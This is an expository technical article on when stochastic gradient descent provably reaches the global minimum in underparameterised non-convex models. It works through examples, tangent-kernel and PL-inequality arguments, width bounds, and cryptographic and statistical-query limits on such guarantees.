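# Global convergence of stochastic gradient descent in underparameterised non-convex models

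## Global minima, stationary points and what makes a model underparameterised

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm behind neural network training. It starts from random parameters, measures the model's error on a small sample of the training data, moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces that error, and repeats. When the loss surface is convex, like a single bowl, a standard argument shows that SGD reaches the bottom. The loss surfaces of neural networks are not convex and can have several valleys of different depths, while SGD uses only the slope at the current parameters.

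Global convergence means that SGD reaches the lowest loss available to the model. Most proofs of global convergence concern overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than training examples. An underparameterised model has too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels on its training set. Guarantees for such models are rarer and require more conditions.

### The SGD update

Take a training set of n examples and write W for the model's parameters. A function ℓᵢ(W) measures the error on example i, and the training loss is the average, L(W) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(W). Computing its gradient ∇L(W) exactly takes a pass over all n examples, which is expensive when n is large, so SGD uses a few examples at a time. Schwartzman (2021), in *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity*, writes out the plain version. At the start of each epoch (one pass over the data) the algorithm shuffles the examples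 and cuts them into batches B of b examples each. For each batch in turn it then makes the update

W ← W − α ∇L_B(W), where L_B(W) = (1/b) Σ ℓᵢ(W) over the examples i in B.

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. An epoch contains n/b updates. The gradient on a randomly drawn batch equals the full gradient on average, but the gradient on any single batch can differ noticeably from it.

### A loss surface with two valleys

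Two parameters and three examples are enough to show how this can go wrong. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, build a training loss out of two examples, each of which is a pit in a flat plain. Doubling one of the examples makes the surface lopsided. With parameters u and v, let

ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ = 1 − exp(−u² − v²) and ℓ₃ = 1 − exp(−(u − 2)² − (v − 2)²).

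Examples 1 and 2 have zero loss at (0, 0), and example 3 has zero loss at (2, 2). The full training loss L is the average of the three examples' losses. It has exactly three stationary points, meaning parameter settings where its gradient is zero.

| Position (u, v), to two decimals | Training loss | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| (0.00, 0.00) | 0.33 | global minimum |
| (2.00, 2.00) | 0.67 | spurious local minimum |
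| (1.12, 1.12) | 0.87 | strict saddle |

The global minimum is the parameter setting with the lowest training loss. Here that loss is 0.33, because a setting that fits examples 1 and 2 fits example 3 badly. Fitting every example exactly, which would bring the loss to zero, is called interpolation, and this model cannot do it. At the spurious local minimum, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, yet the loss is twice that of the global minimum. A strict saddle is a stationary point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction, which here is along the line joining the two minima (curvature −0.74). The loss curves upward across that line (curvature +0.25).

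From (1, 1), descent along the full gradient leads to the global minimum. SGD starts from the same point with a step size of 0.5 and one example per batch. If the first batch holds example 1 or 2, the update goes to (0.86, 0.86), towards the global minimum. If it holds example 3, the update goes to (1.14, 1.14), across the saddle, where the full gradient leads to the spurious minimum. The first step therefore has a one-in-three chance of putting the run on the spurious minimum's side of the saddle, though a later step may bring it back.

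### What "converges" can mean

Theorems about SGD use the word "converges" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is convergence to a stationary point, which is all one can prove by assuming only that the gradient changes smoothly with the parameters, as Islamov and colleagues point out. In the three-example picture, this allows any of the three losses in the table. The theorems usually guarantee even less, only that the gradient becomes small at some step. At (5, 5), far out on the plain, the gradient has length 0.00000004, but the loss is 1.00, worse than at any of the three stationary points. Assumptions such as the PL inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*) with L* the global minimum loss, rule out such points, because under them a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss.

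Convergence to a local minimum excludes the saddle but not the valley at 0.67.

A stronger claim is that SGD reaches a neighbourhood of the global minimum, so that the loss ends within some margin δ of L*. SGD with a fixed step size can rarely do better when the model cannot interpolate. For example, suppose a model predicts the same number w for two examples, labelled 0 and 1, and is trained with squared error. The best choice is w = 0.5, where the gradients on the two examples are +1 and −1. These cancel in the average, but SGD uses one at a time, so with α = 0.1 it moves to 0.4 or 0.6 on the next step. Shrinking the step size over time removes this fluctuation. In a model that interpolates, every example's gradient is zero at the global minimum, so SGD stays there even with a fixed step size.

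With a margin of δ = 0.4, a neighbourhood guarantee in the three-example picture would also cover the spurious minimum, and would be less useful than a guarantee of reaching a local minimum.

The strongest claim is that SGD converges to the global minimum, with the loss tending to L*. This is of little use unless the theorem also gives the number of steps, because noise that could in principle carry a run out of any valley may take impractically long to do so.

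### Loss, accuracy and test error

All of these claims concern the loss. Classification accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right, can rank models in the opposite order. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on each of ten two-class examples. Its accuracy is 100% and its average loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.67. A second model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and 0.40 on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but its average loss is 0.10. SGD follows the gradient of the loss because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. A theorem about accuracy therefore has to connect accuracy to the loss. Schwartzman's theorem, which derives accuracy on the whole dataset from progress on batches, does this by assuming that gradient steps raise accuracy on the batches.

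Convergence results do not directly establish how large the error on new data will be. Schwartzman explicitly sets generalisation aside, and his dataset is always the training set. Some theory of small networks instead uses the population loss, an average over every possible input, so training and test error cannot differ. This simplifies the mathematics, but a result about the population loss does not automatically apply to a finite training set.

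### Three ways to count

The most common definition of an underparameterised model compares the number of parameters with the number of training examples. Fitting q output numbers on each of N examples with D parameters means solving qN equations in D unknowns. If D is larger than qN and the model is expressive enough, the exact solutions form a surface of dimension D − qN, according to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025). The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise say that there should be many zero-loss solutions once parameters outnumber examples. If D is smaller than qN, there is generically no exact solution, and the best fit is usually an isolated point. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of interpolation in deep learning, notes that underparameterised problems are typically convex close to their local minima,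 while overparameterised ones are generically non-convex even there.

A model's parameter count can overstate its flexibility. For example, a model that predicts (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀)x has a thousand parameters but can fit only a straight line through the origin.

Bit counting avoids this by counting the different functions the model can compute. If B bits completely describe a model, it can compute at most 2^B functions, whereas n yes-or-no labels can form 2ⁿ patterns. When B is less than n, the model cannot fit some patterns, and when B = n − 10, it can fit fewer than one in a thousand. Schwartzman does this kind of count with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. He applies it to the function the model computes rather than to its list of weights. The two complexities can differ greatly, as in his example of a complicated high-degree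 polynomial over a finite field that evaluates to zero everywhere.

A language model can memorise far fewer bits than its weights take up. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any gain must come from memory. They increased the amount of data until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits added no capacity. The figure also depends on the network and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter on random data for its own small transformers, and treats this as the storage achieved, not an upper limit.

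Neuron counts define underparameterisation in the teacher-student setting, a test bed in which a student network learns from labels produced by a teacher network of known size. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, call the student underparameterised when it has fewer hidden neurons than the teacher. A student with at least as many can copy every teacher neuron and switch off any extra neurons of its own, so the optimal loss is zero. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, also measure the student's size against the teacher's, but warn that practitioners usually use "overparameterisation" to compare the number of parameters with the amount of data.

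The same network can be underparameterised under one of these definitions and not under another. For example, a student network with 10 hidden neurons might be trained on 1,000 examples labelled by a teacher network with 8. Each input has 20 coordinates, and each yes-or-no label records whether the teacher's output exceeds some threshold.

- By neurons the student is overparameterised, 10 against 8.
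- By parameters it is underparameterised. Each neuron has 20 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, which makes 210 parameters for 1,000 examples.
- By bits the answer turns on which bits one counts. At 32 bits per parameter the student stores 6,720 bits, more than the 1,000 in the labels. If the 3.6 usable bits that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers held here too, it would have 756, which is fewer.

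The student can fit these labels perfectly by copying the teacher, but it would very likely fail to fit 1,000 labels chosen by coin flips. Counting neurons concerns whether a model is big enough for one given target, while the other two counts concern arbitrary labels.

### Where large language models stand

Language models are the main practical reason to care about the underparameterised case. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a large body of text, so each token in that text is something to fit. Four developers' reports from 2026 give the sizes: *K2-Horizon*, from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, both from DeepSeek-AI; and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues.

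| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon "7B" | 9.0 billion | 21.9 trillion | about 2,400 |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | about 40 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | about 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including its memory module | 748 billion | 45 trillion | about 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | about 21 |

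The token counts are totals processed in training and may include some text more than once. Tokens still outnumber parameters by a factor of at least 20 in every row. This is partly by design, because the Chinchilla study of 2022 proposed roughly 20 training tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as widely used.

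The equations-and-unknowns argument counts outputs, not examples, so the proper unit is the token. The K2-Horizon flagship has some 200 parameters for each of its roughly 1.8 billion training sequences, but each sequence is 8,192 tokens long and requires thousands of separate predictions. The model also has too few bits to memorise arbitrary labels on that scale, even if every stored bit were usable. Its released weights take up 758 gigabytes, or about 6 trillion bits, which is 0.4 bits per training token. An arbitrary label drawn from its vocabulary of 250,624 tokens would need nearly 18 bits.

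These runs used more complex optimizers than the plain SGD that the theory covers. K2-Horizon's developers used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity Large used Muon, which transforms the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

The other difference is the minimum loss. The scaling law from the Chinchilla study, one of four that Kricheli and colleagues analyse, models the loss as A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E, for N parameters and D tokens, and the constant E remains however large N and D become. When a model can interpolate, a training loss near zero proves that SGD has found a global minimum. An underparameterised language model has a global minimum above zero, at an unknown value, so the loss curve alone cannot show whether training reached it.

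## How spare parameters make convergence provable

SGD uses only the gradient at the current parameters, so a proof that it reaches the global minimum has to relate the size of the gradient to how far the loss is above its minimum. A few lines of linear algebra establish this relation when the model has enough parameters, but one step of the argument fails in smaller models.

### Smoothness guarantees a small gradient

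A loss is smooth with constant C if moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most C times that distance. Consider the straight line from W to W′. A fraction s of the way along it, the gradient differs from ∇L(W) by at most Cs‖W′ − W‖. Integrating over s from 0 to 1, which contributes a factor of ½, gives the descent lemma:

L(W′) ≤ L(W) + ∇L(W)·(W′ − W) + (C/2)‖W′ − W‖².

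An SGD step sets W′ = W − αg, where g is the gradient on the current batch. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, derive the inequality for this case:

L(W′) ≤ L(W) − α∇L(W)·g + (Cα²/2)‖g‖².

Suppose that every batch is a fresh random draw, so that g equals ∇L(W) on average, and that the variance of g (its average squared distance from ∇L(W)) never exceeds v. The average of ‖g‖² is then at most ‖∇L(W)‖² + v. For step sizes up to 1/C this leaves

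E[L(W′)] ≤ L(W) − (α/2)‖∇L(W)‖² + Cα²v/2,

where E stands for the average over the random batch. The gradient term lowers the loss and the noise term raises it.

Adding up this inequality over T steps gives a guarantee for the whole run. The intermediate losses cancel, the final loss is at least L*, and what remains is

average of E‖∇L‖² over the run ≤ 2(L(W₀) − L*)/(αT) + Cαv.

A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both terms shrink as 1/√T, so a long enough run must pass through a point with a small gradient. Halving the guaranteed bound on the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps.

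L* enters this bound only as a lower limit on the loss, and the derivation never measures how far above that limit the run is. The bound therefore allows a run to end at the spurious minimum in the three-example picture, or far out on its plain.

### What the PL inequality adds

The PL inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*), supplies the missing link. Putting it in place of the squared gradient turns the one-step bound into

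E[L(W′) − L*] ≤ (1 − αμ)(L(W) − L*) + Cα²v/2.

Apart from the noise, every step now removes at least a fraction αμ of the excess loss. After T steps the expected excess is at most (1 − αμ)^T times its initial value, plus a noise floor of Cαv/(2μ). With αμ = 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the first term by a factor of about 23,000. A smaller step size lowers the noise floor but slows the descent.

Interpolation removes the floor because the gradient noise then fades as the loss approaches zero. An and Lu assume that the variance of the batch gradient is at most proportional to the loss, and obtain geometric convergence with a fixed step size. SGD is usually slower than this even on convex losses, but Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) point out in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that it converges geometrically on a strongly convex loss when all the examples share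 a minimiser.

The argument needs the PL inequality, or one of several conditions that can replace it, to hold at every point the run visits, but it does not need convexity. The remaining step is to prove the inequality for an actual model.

### The inequality from the tangent kernel

For squared loss, the inequality comes from asking how freely the parameters can adjust the model's outputs. Let r be the vector of n residuals, each a prediction minus its label, so that L = ‖r‖²/(2n). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the D parameters. The chain rule gives ∇L = Jᵀr/n, and therefore

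‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/n² ≥ λ_min‖r‖²/n² = (2λ_min/n)L.

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ, and the last equality uses ‖r‖² = 2nL. This is the PL inequality with μ = λ_min/n and L* = 0.

When λ_min is positive, a small change in the parameters can move the n outputs in any direction, including towards the labels. Some change always improves the fit, so the model cannot get stuck at a positive loss. The derivation does not use the labels, so a lower bound on λ_min covers every labelling of the same inputs, including random ones.

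### How width keeps the kernel away from zero

The inequality is useful only if λ_min stays above some positive number for the whole run. Proofs first show that λ_min is bounded away from zero at the random starting point, then that it remains so during training.

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the kernel is a sum of one contribution per neuron. With random initial weights, this sum divided by m approaches a fixed matrix as m grows. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, study that matrix for ReLU neurons, which map z to max(0, z). They assume the input vectors have length 1 and share one constant coordinate, and show that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when all the inputs are distinct. If every two inputs are at least φ apart, the eigenvalue is at least of order φ/n².

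A rough calculation shows why training then leaves the kernel almost unchanged. Suppose the network's output is a sum over m neurons multiplied by 1/√m. If every neuron's weights move by about 1/√m, each neuron changes the output by about 1/m, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, weights of size about 1 need to move by only 0.01 to correct an error of size 1. The neurons' derivatives hardly change when the weights move so little, so the kernel hardly changes either.

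The full proofs run this argument in a loop. While the kernel is close to its initial value, the loss falls geometrically, so the steps shrink geometrically too. Their total length is therefore finite, and in a wide enough network it is too short to move the kernel far from its initial value. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) bases the loop on a simple bound for the smallest singular value of the matrix of hidden-layer outputs for all the examples. This singular value sets the rate at which the loss falls, and it can decrease by at most the norm of the input matrix times the distance the hidden weights have moved.

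Width also helps with the non-smoothness of ReLU networks. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the gradient can jump and the descent lemma does not apply. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* explains that following the negative gradient could then in principle raise the loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues address this with a property they call semi-smoothness, a version of the descent lemma with an extra term that depends on the step length and matters less as the network gets wider.

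Both repairs work only near the random starting point. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a network in this region behaves almost exactly like a linear model built from its derivatives at the starting point. Other authors call this regime lazy training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training often leaves the region, but in their SGD experiments on standard image classifiers, the gradient stayed large enough to keep lowering the loss.

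### What happens with too few parameters

The matrix J has n rows and D columns, so the rank of JJᵀ is at most D. When D is smaller than n, at least n − D of the kernel's eigenvalues are zero, so λ_min = 0 and the inequality reduces to ‖∇L‖² ≥ 0, which is true of any function. This follows from the shape of the matrix, so no choice of architecture or initialisation avoids it. The K2-Horizon flagship language model has about 40 pretraining tokens per parameter, so even with a single output per token, at least 97% of its kernel's eigenvalues would be zero.

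The smallest example has one parameter and two data points. Let f(x) = wx, and let the points be (1, 1) and (2, 1).

- The derivatives of the two outputs with respect to w are 1 and 2, so JJᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 5.
- The loss is L = ((w − 1)² + (2w − 1)²)/4, which is lowest at w = 0.6.
- At that point the residuals are −0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05 and the gradient is zero.

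The residual vector (−0.4, 0.2) lies along the direction with eigenvalue 0, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is 0.05. The inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ cL therefore fails here for every c > 0.

SGD still solves this problem. The loss is a parabola, L = 0.05 + 1.25(w − 0.6)², which satisfies the PL inequality with L* = 0.05 and μ = 2.5, so SGD with a gradually shrinking step size converges to w = 0.6. The kernel argument cannot prove this because it can only prove convergence to zero loss, but convexity can. For a small neural network, usually neither argument is available, and in some small ReLU networks SGD does fail to reach the global minimum.

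Adding a parameter restores the kernel argument. For f(x) = wx + b on the same two points, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.15 and 6.85, and the line with w = 0 and b = 1 fits both points exactly.

Changing the labels can also restore the lower bound on ‖∇L‖² in terms of L. If the second point is (2, 2) instead of (2, 1), the residuals of the one-parameter model are always a multiple of (1, 2), the direction with eigenvalue 5. Then ‖∇L‖² = 5L, and the zero eigenvalue doesn't matter. But a proof along these lines needs an assumption about the labels, unlike the argument for wide networks.

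### Width requirements since 2018

The rank condition requires only as many parameters as outputs. The early proofs required far more because they used worst-case bounds on every change in the kernel. Allen-Zhu and colleagues required a hidden width polynomial in the depth and the number of examples, n, and said they had not tried to make the polynomial small. Zou and Gu put that width at n²⁴ times the twelfth power of the depth. They reduced n²⁴ to n⁸ for gradient descent on the full dataset, but only to n¹⁷ divided by the fourth power of the batch size for SGD, because noise from individual batches makes the parameters travel further during training.

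| Result | Training method | Network | Hidden width, up to constants and logarithms | Power of n alone, for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | SGD | deep ReLU | n²⁴ × depth¹² | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | SGD | deep ReLU | n¹⁷ × depth¹² | 10⁵¹ |
| Zou and Gu | full gradient | deep ReLU | n⁸ × depth¹² | 10²⁴ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | SGD | one hidden layer, ReLU | n^1.25 | about 5,600 |

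The widths in the first three rows also grow as the inputs get closer together. By 2021 a proof by Nguyen had lowered the width required for full gradient descent on ReLU networks to n² with one hidden layer and n³ for deep networks. For smooth activation functions, which have no kink, Polaczyk and Cyranka list results that need a width only proportional to n, including one for SGD.

Their own n^1.25 theorem for ReLU is proved only for SGD with sufficiently small steps, and it doesn't specify how small. They first prove convergence for training in continuous time, then show that SGD with small enough steps stays close to the continuous path. With steps that small, the randomness of the batches averages out, so the theorem covers SGD when it behaves like full-batch gradient descent.

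The kernel method can come close to the limit that the rank condition sets. A network with one hidden layer of width m and inputs of dimension d has about md parameters, so the limit is a width of about n/d. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) tabulates earlier convergence analyses, including a 2022 theorem by Montanari and Zhong that needs a width of just this order, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, continuous-time training, and an output scaling large enough to keep the network in its linear regime. Sharper bounds of this type can therefore extend the kernel method down to D ≈ n, but not below, where the kernel is singular.

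### Noise that replaces closeness to the start

The proofs described so far keep the parameters close to their starting point. Tsipory and colleagues' own theorem drops this restriction and uses noise to control the kernel. They study Langevin dynamics, which is continuous-time gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, together with a matching amount of weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). This differs from SGD, whose noise depends on the data and the current parameters.

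The inverse temperature Q is large when the noise is weak. The weight decay is chosen so that the long-run distribution of the parameters is their initial Gaussian distribution reweighted by exp(−QL). By a form of the second law of thermodynamics, the distribution of the parameters can never move further from this long-run distribution, under a suitable measure of distance. Tsipory and colleagues use this to bound the probability of rare events. An event with probability p at initialisation has probability at most roughly p^(c/Q) at any later time, for some constant c.

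The relevant rare event is λ_min falling below a fixed fraction of its typical value. The width requirement follows in three steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the data.

1. At initialisation, this event has a probability of about exp(−m/n) for width m. At later times the bound becomes exp(−m/(nQ)), so m must be larger than nQ.
2. The noise keeps the expected loss of a network with one hidden layer from falling below a floor of about n/Q, so Q must be larger than n.
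3. Together these give a width of order n².

For deep networks the proof gives a higher floor, about n²/Q, and the required width is of order n³.

Given this width, the expected loss falls exponentially to the floor, at a rate that does not depend on the noise level. The theorem covers squared loss, smooth activation functions (bounded in the last hidden layer), well-separated inputs and any bounded labels. The floor stays above zero while the noise is on. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also show that switching the noise off after a set time and continuing to train brings the loss to zero. The probability of this tends to 1 as n grows, provided that the input dimension grows more slowly than √n.

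Adding noise has not extended the convergence proof to smaller networks. The best comparable noiseless results that Tsipory and colleagues cite need a width of order n^(5/3) with one hidden layer and n² for deep networks, both smaller than the widths their own result requires. Noise does let the network change more during training. In their experiments with a small network, the matrix J turned far from its initial direction during noisy training, which would not happen in the lazy regime. But the proof still needs a positive λ_min, and hence at least as many parameters as outputs.

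A convergence guarantee with stronger noise would have to restrict the labels. An earlier theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss under the same dynamics, and the gap vanishes if Q grows more slowly than n. If a convergence theorem guaranteed a low training loss at such a Q for every labelling, the test loss would also be low on random labels, which is impossible.

### General architectures, including transformers

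Most of these theorems concern plain layered networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a much broader family, including the multi-layer transformers behind language models. The training method is gradient descent on the full dataset, with step sizes that do not have to shrink as the network gets wider.

For N examples with d output numbers each, the general condition requires one layer that has more than Nd parameters and whose derivatives can reach full rank. This is close to the minimum that the rank argument permits. Wang verifies a stricter condition for transformers, in which the hidden width of the last feedforward block must itself exceed Nd. With 1,000 examples and 512 output numbers each, the block would need more than 512,000 hidden neurons. The original transformer of 2017, which also used vectors of 512 numbers, had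 2,048 in each feedforward block. The output matrix of that last block alone would have about 262 million parameters to fit 512,000 numbers. The other layers can be narrow, but the model as a whole is heavily overparameterised.

Wang's main theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is small, for almost every initialisation and all but finitely many step sizes below a threshold. It does not guarantee a global minimum. The proof uses the same kernel inequality, but with an eigenvalue λ_s that may be different at every step s. Wang shows that λ_s is always positive, so each step multiplies the loss by a factor below 1. However, the loss may not tend to zero if λ_s does. For example, the factors 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16, … are all below 1, but their product never falls below one half.

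In a separate theorem that does concern global minima, Wang proves that every stationary point outside a certain set of parameters is a global minimiser. This exceptional set has measure zero, so a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing in it. The theorem does not establish global convergence, because nothing guarantees that a run will end at a stationary point outside the exceptional set. A single spurious local minimum has measure zero, yet gradient descent can reach it from a whole valley of starting points. Wang notes that gradient descent may approach points in the exceptional set from outside, and that the theorem describes the landscape rather than the result of training.

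### Infinitely wide models

Another line of work avoids the kernel. It takes a model that averages the contributions of m neurons, describes it by the distribution of the neurons' parameters, and lets m go to infinity. The model's prediction is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the predictions is also convex in the distribution, although it is not convex in the parameters of the individual neurons. This approach allows the global minimum to be above zero and the neurons to move far from where they started.

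Convexity alone does not guarantee convergence to an optimum, because training moves each neuron along its own gradient and cannot rearrange the distribution freely. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, prove that such training cannot converge to a non-optimal distribution. Suppose, for contradiction, that the distribution converges to a non-optimal limit. Under their technical conditions there is then an "escape region" of neuron parameters, in which the squared length of a neuron's output weights grows at a rate of at least c > 0 for as long as the distribution stays near that limit. If the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space, a positive share p of the neurons is in this region at some late time. After a further time t, the average squared output weight is at least p·c·t. This lower bound grows indefinitely,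 whereas convergence in the sense of the theorem requires the average to stay bounded.

Earlier results of this type mainly covered ReLU-like activations, or bounded activations in single-output networks. Petit and colleagues extend them to two-layer networks with several outputs and common smooth activations such as GELU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. Some of their conditions are hard to check. For example, one construction assumes, without proof, that a certain function built from the data and the limiting distribution has a level at which its slope is never zero.

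They also extend the result to finite networks. Under the same conditions, for any chosen margin, there is a width beyond which training ends within that margin of the best loss the infinitely wide model can reach. They give no formula for this width, so one cannot compare it with n or tell whether any underparameterised network would qualify.

The theorem's largest assumption is that the distribution of neurons converges during training. If it does, its limit is a global minimiser. The theorem does not rule out a run in which some weights grow forever and the distribution never converges.

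## Why no guarantee for small models can cover every dataset

The convergence proofs for wide networks hold for any labels, including random ones. A wide network trained on labels set by coin flips reaches zero training loss but is still wrong about half the time on new examples. Training can therefore be easy even when predicting the labels of new examples is impossible.

A small model that fits far more examples than its bits could store must also predict new examples well. A theorem that SGD quickly reaches the global minimum of small models on every dataset would therefore imply that SGD can efficiently learn every function that small models can compute. Some of those functions are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, so no such theorem can hold.

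### From fitting to predicting

Bits are the right measure of model size here because a model of B bits can compute at most 2^B functions. If the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test examples, the gap between training and test error (the share of examples the model gets wrong in each set) can be bounded in terms of B and n.

1. Fix one function before seeing the data. Its training error is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).
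2. Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all 2^B functions at once. The probability that any of them breaks it is at most 2^B exp(−2nε²).
3. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function the model can compute satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For example, a network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each has B = 160,000. With 10 million examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.074. If the training error is 1%, the test error is at most 8.4%. If the labels are coin flips, every function has a test error of 50%, so no parameter setting of this network has a training error below 42.6%.

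If the network had as many 16-bit parameters as examples, the square root would be about 2.4. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound would be uninformative.

### What an unrestricted guarantee would imply

If SGD were guaranteed to bring small networks to the global minimum on every dataset, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, it could learn any efficiently computable function from random examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a polynomial-size network that computes it. When such a function supplies the training labels, the global minimum of the training loss is zero, and SGD would reach it. Given enough examples, still only polynomially many, the trained network would also predict new labels well.

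A guarantee that small models reach a global minimum on every dataset could be used to break ciphers. A cipher is fast to compute with its secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits. A small network can compute the cipher with the key built into its weights. Training such a network to a global minimum on recorded inputs and outputs would let it predict new outputs, which would break the cipher. Abbe and colleagues note that such a guarantee is impossible if one-way functions exist, as all of modern cryptography assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

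This argument rules out only guarantees that are both fast and valid for every dataset. Trying all 2^160,000 parameter settings of the example network finds its global minimum on any dataset, but takes far too long. A fast guarantee may still hold for some datasets. The argument doesn't contradict theorems about wide networks, because a wide network can fit the cipher's recorded outputs exactly and still predict the next one no better than chance.

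### Statistical queries and parity

The cryptographic argument rests on an unproved assumption. There is also a lower bound that needs no such assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that use the data through averages. It goes back to *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998), a paper on designing algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong.

In a statistical query, the algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) of a labelled example, where q takes values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It receives some number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution, and never sees an individual example. The algorithm counts as efficient if both the number of queries and 1/τ are at most polynomial.

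Parity functions are the standard example of what this model cannot learn. Each input is d bits with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in a secret subset S of the positions. The label is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d such functions, one for each choice of S. The argument for why queries reveal so little about S when the inputs are uniformly random has four steps.

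1. Two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two subsets, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest.
2. The label affects a query only through a correlation. Since y is +1 or −1, q(x, y) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 + y·h(x), where h(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2. The first part is the same for every S.
3. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with h add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ.
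4. For all the others, a reply that treats the correlation as zero is within the tolerance. One query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, so finding S takes about 2^d τ² queries.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this count as the intuition behind the theorem. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) states a general lower bound, which for parity is (2^d τ² − 1)/2 queries.

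The same problem is easy for an algorithm that can use individual examples. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in unknowns s₁, …, s_d, where sᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to S. For instance, if d = 3 and the inputs 101, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 0 and 1, then s₁ + s₃ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1. The first and third equations give s₂ = 0, so s₃ = 0 and s₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination solves larger systems in the same way, and usually needs only a few more than d examples.

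### What the bound means for gradient descent

Each coordinate of the gradient is an average, over examples, of the derivative of the loss on one example. That derivative is a function of x and y, so an approximate value of the coordinate is the answer to a statistical query. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) concludes that Kearns's parity result therefore applies to algorithms that use approximate gradients.

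The 10,000-parameter network from above shows how large the obstacle is, because it can compute the parity of any subset S of d = 99 bits. With one hidden layer, it can add up the bits in S, written as 0 and 1, and pass the sum through a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. This takes 99 ReLU neurons, each with 99 input weights, a bias and an output weight, for a total of 9,999 parameters. If SGD reached the global minimum on 10 million random examples of any such parity, the network would have a test error of at most 7.4%.

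With τ = 0.001, however, learning an unknown parity of 99 bits takes about 6 × 10²³ queries. Each gradient step on 9,999 parameters counts as 9,999 queries, so training needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ steps.

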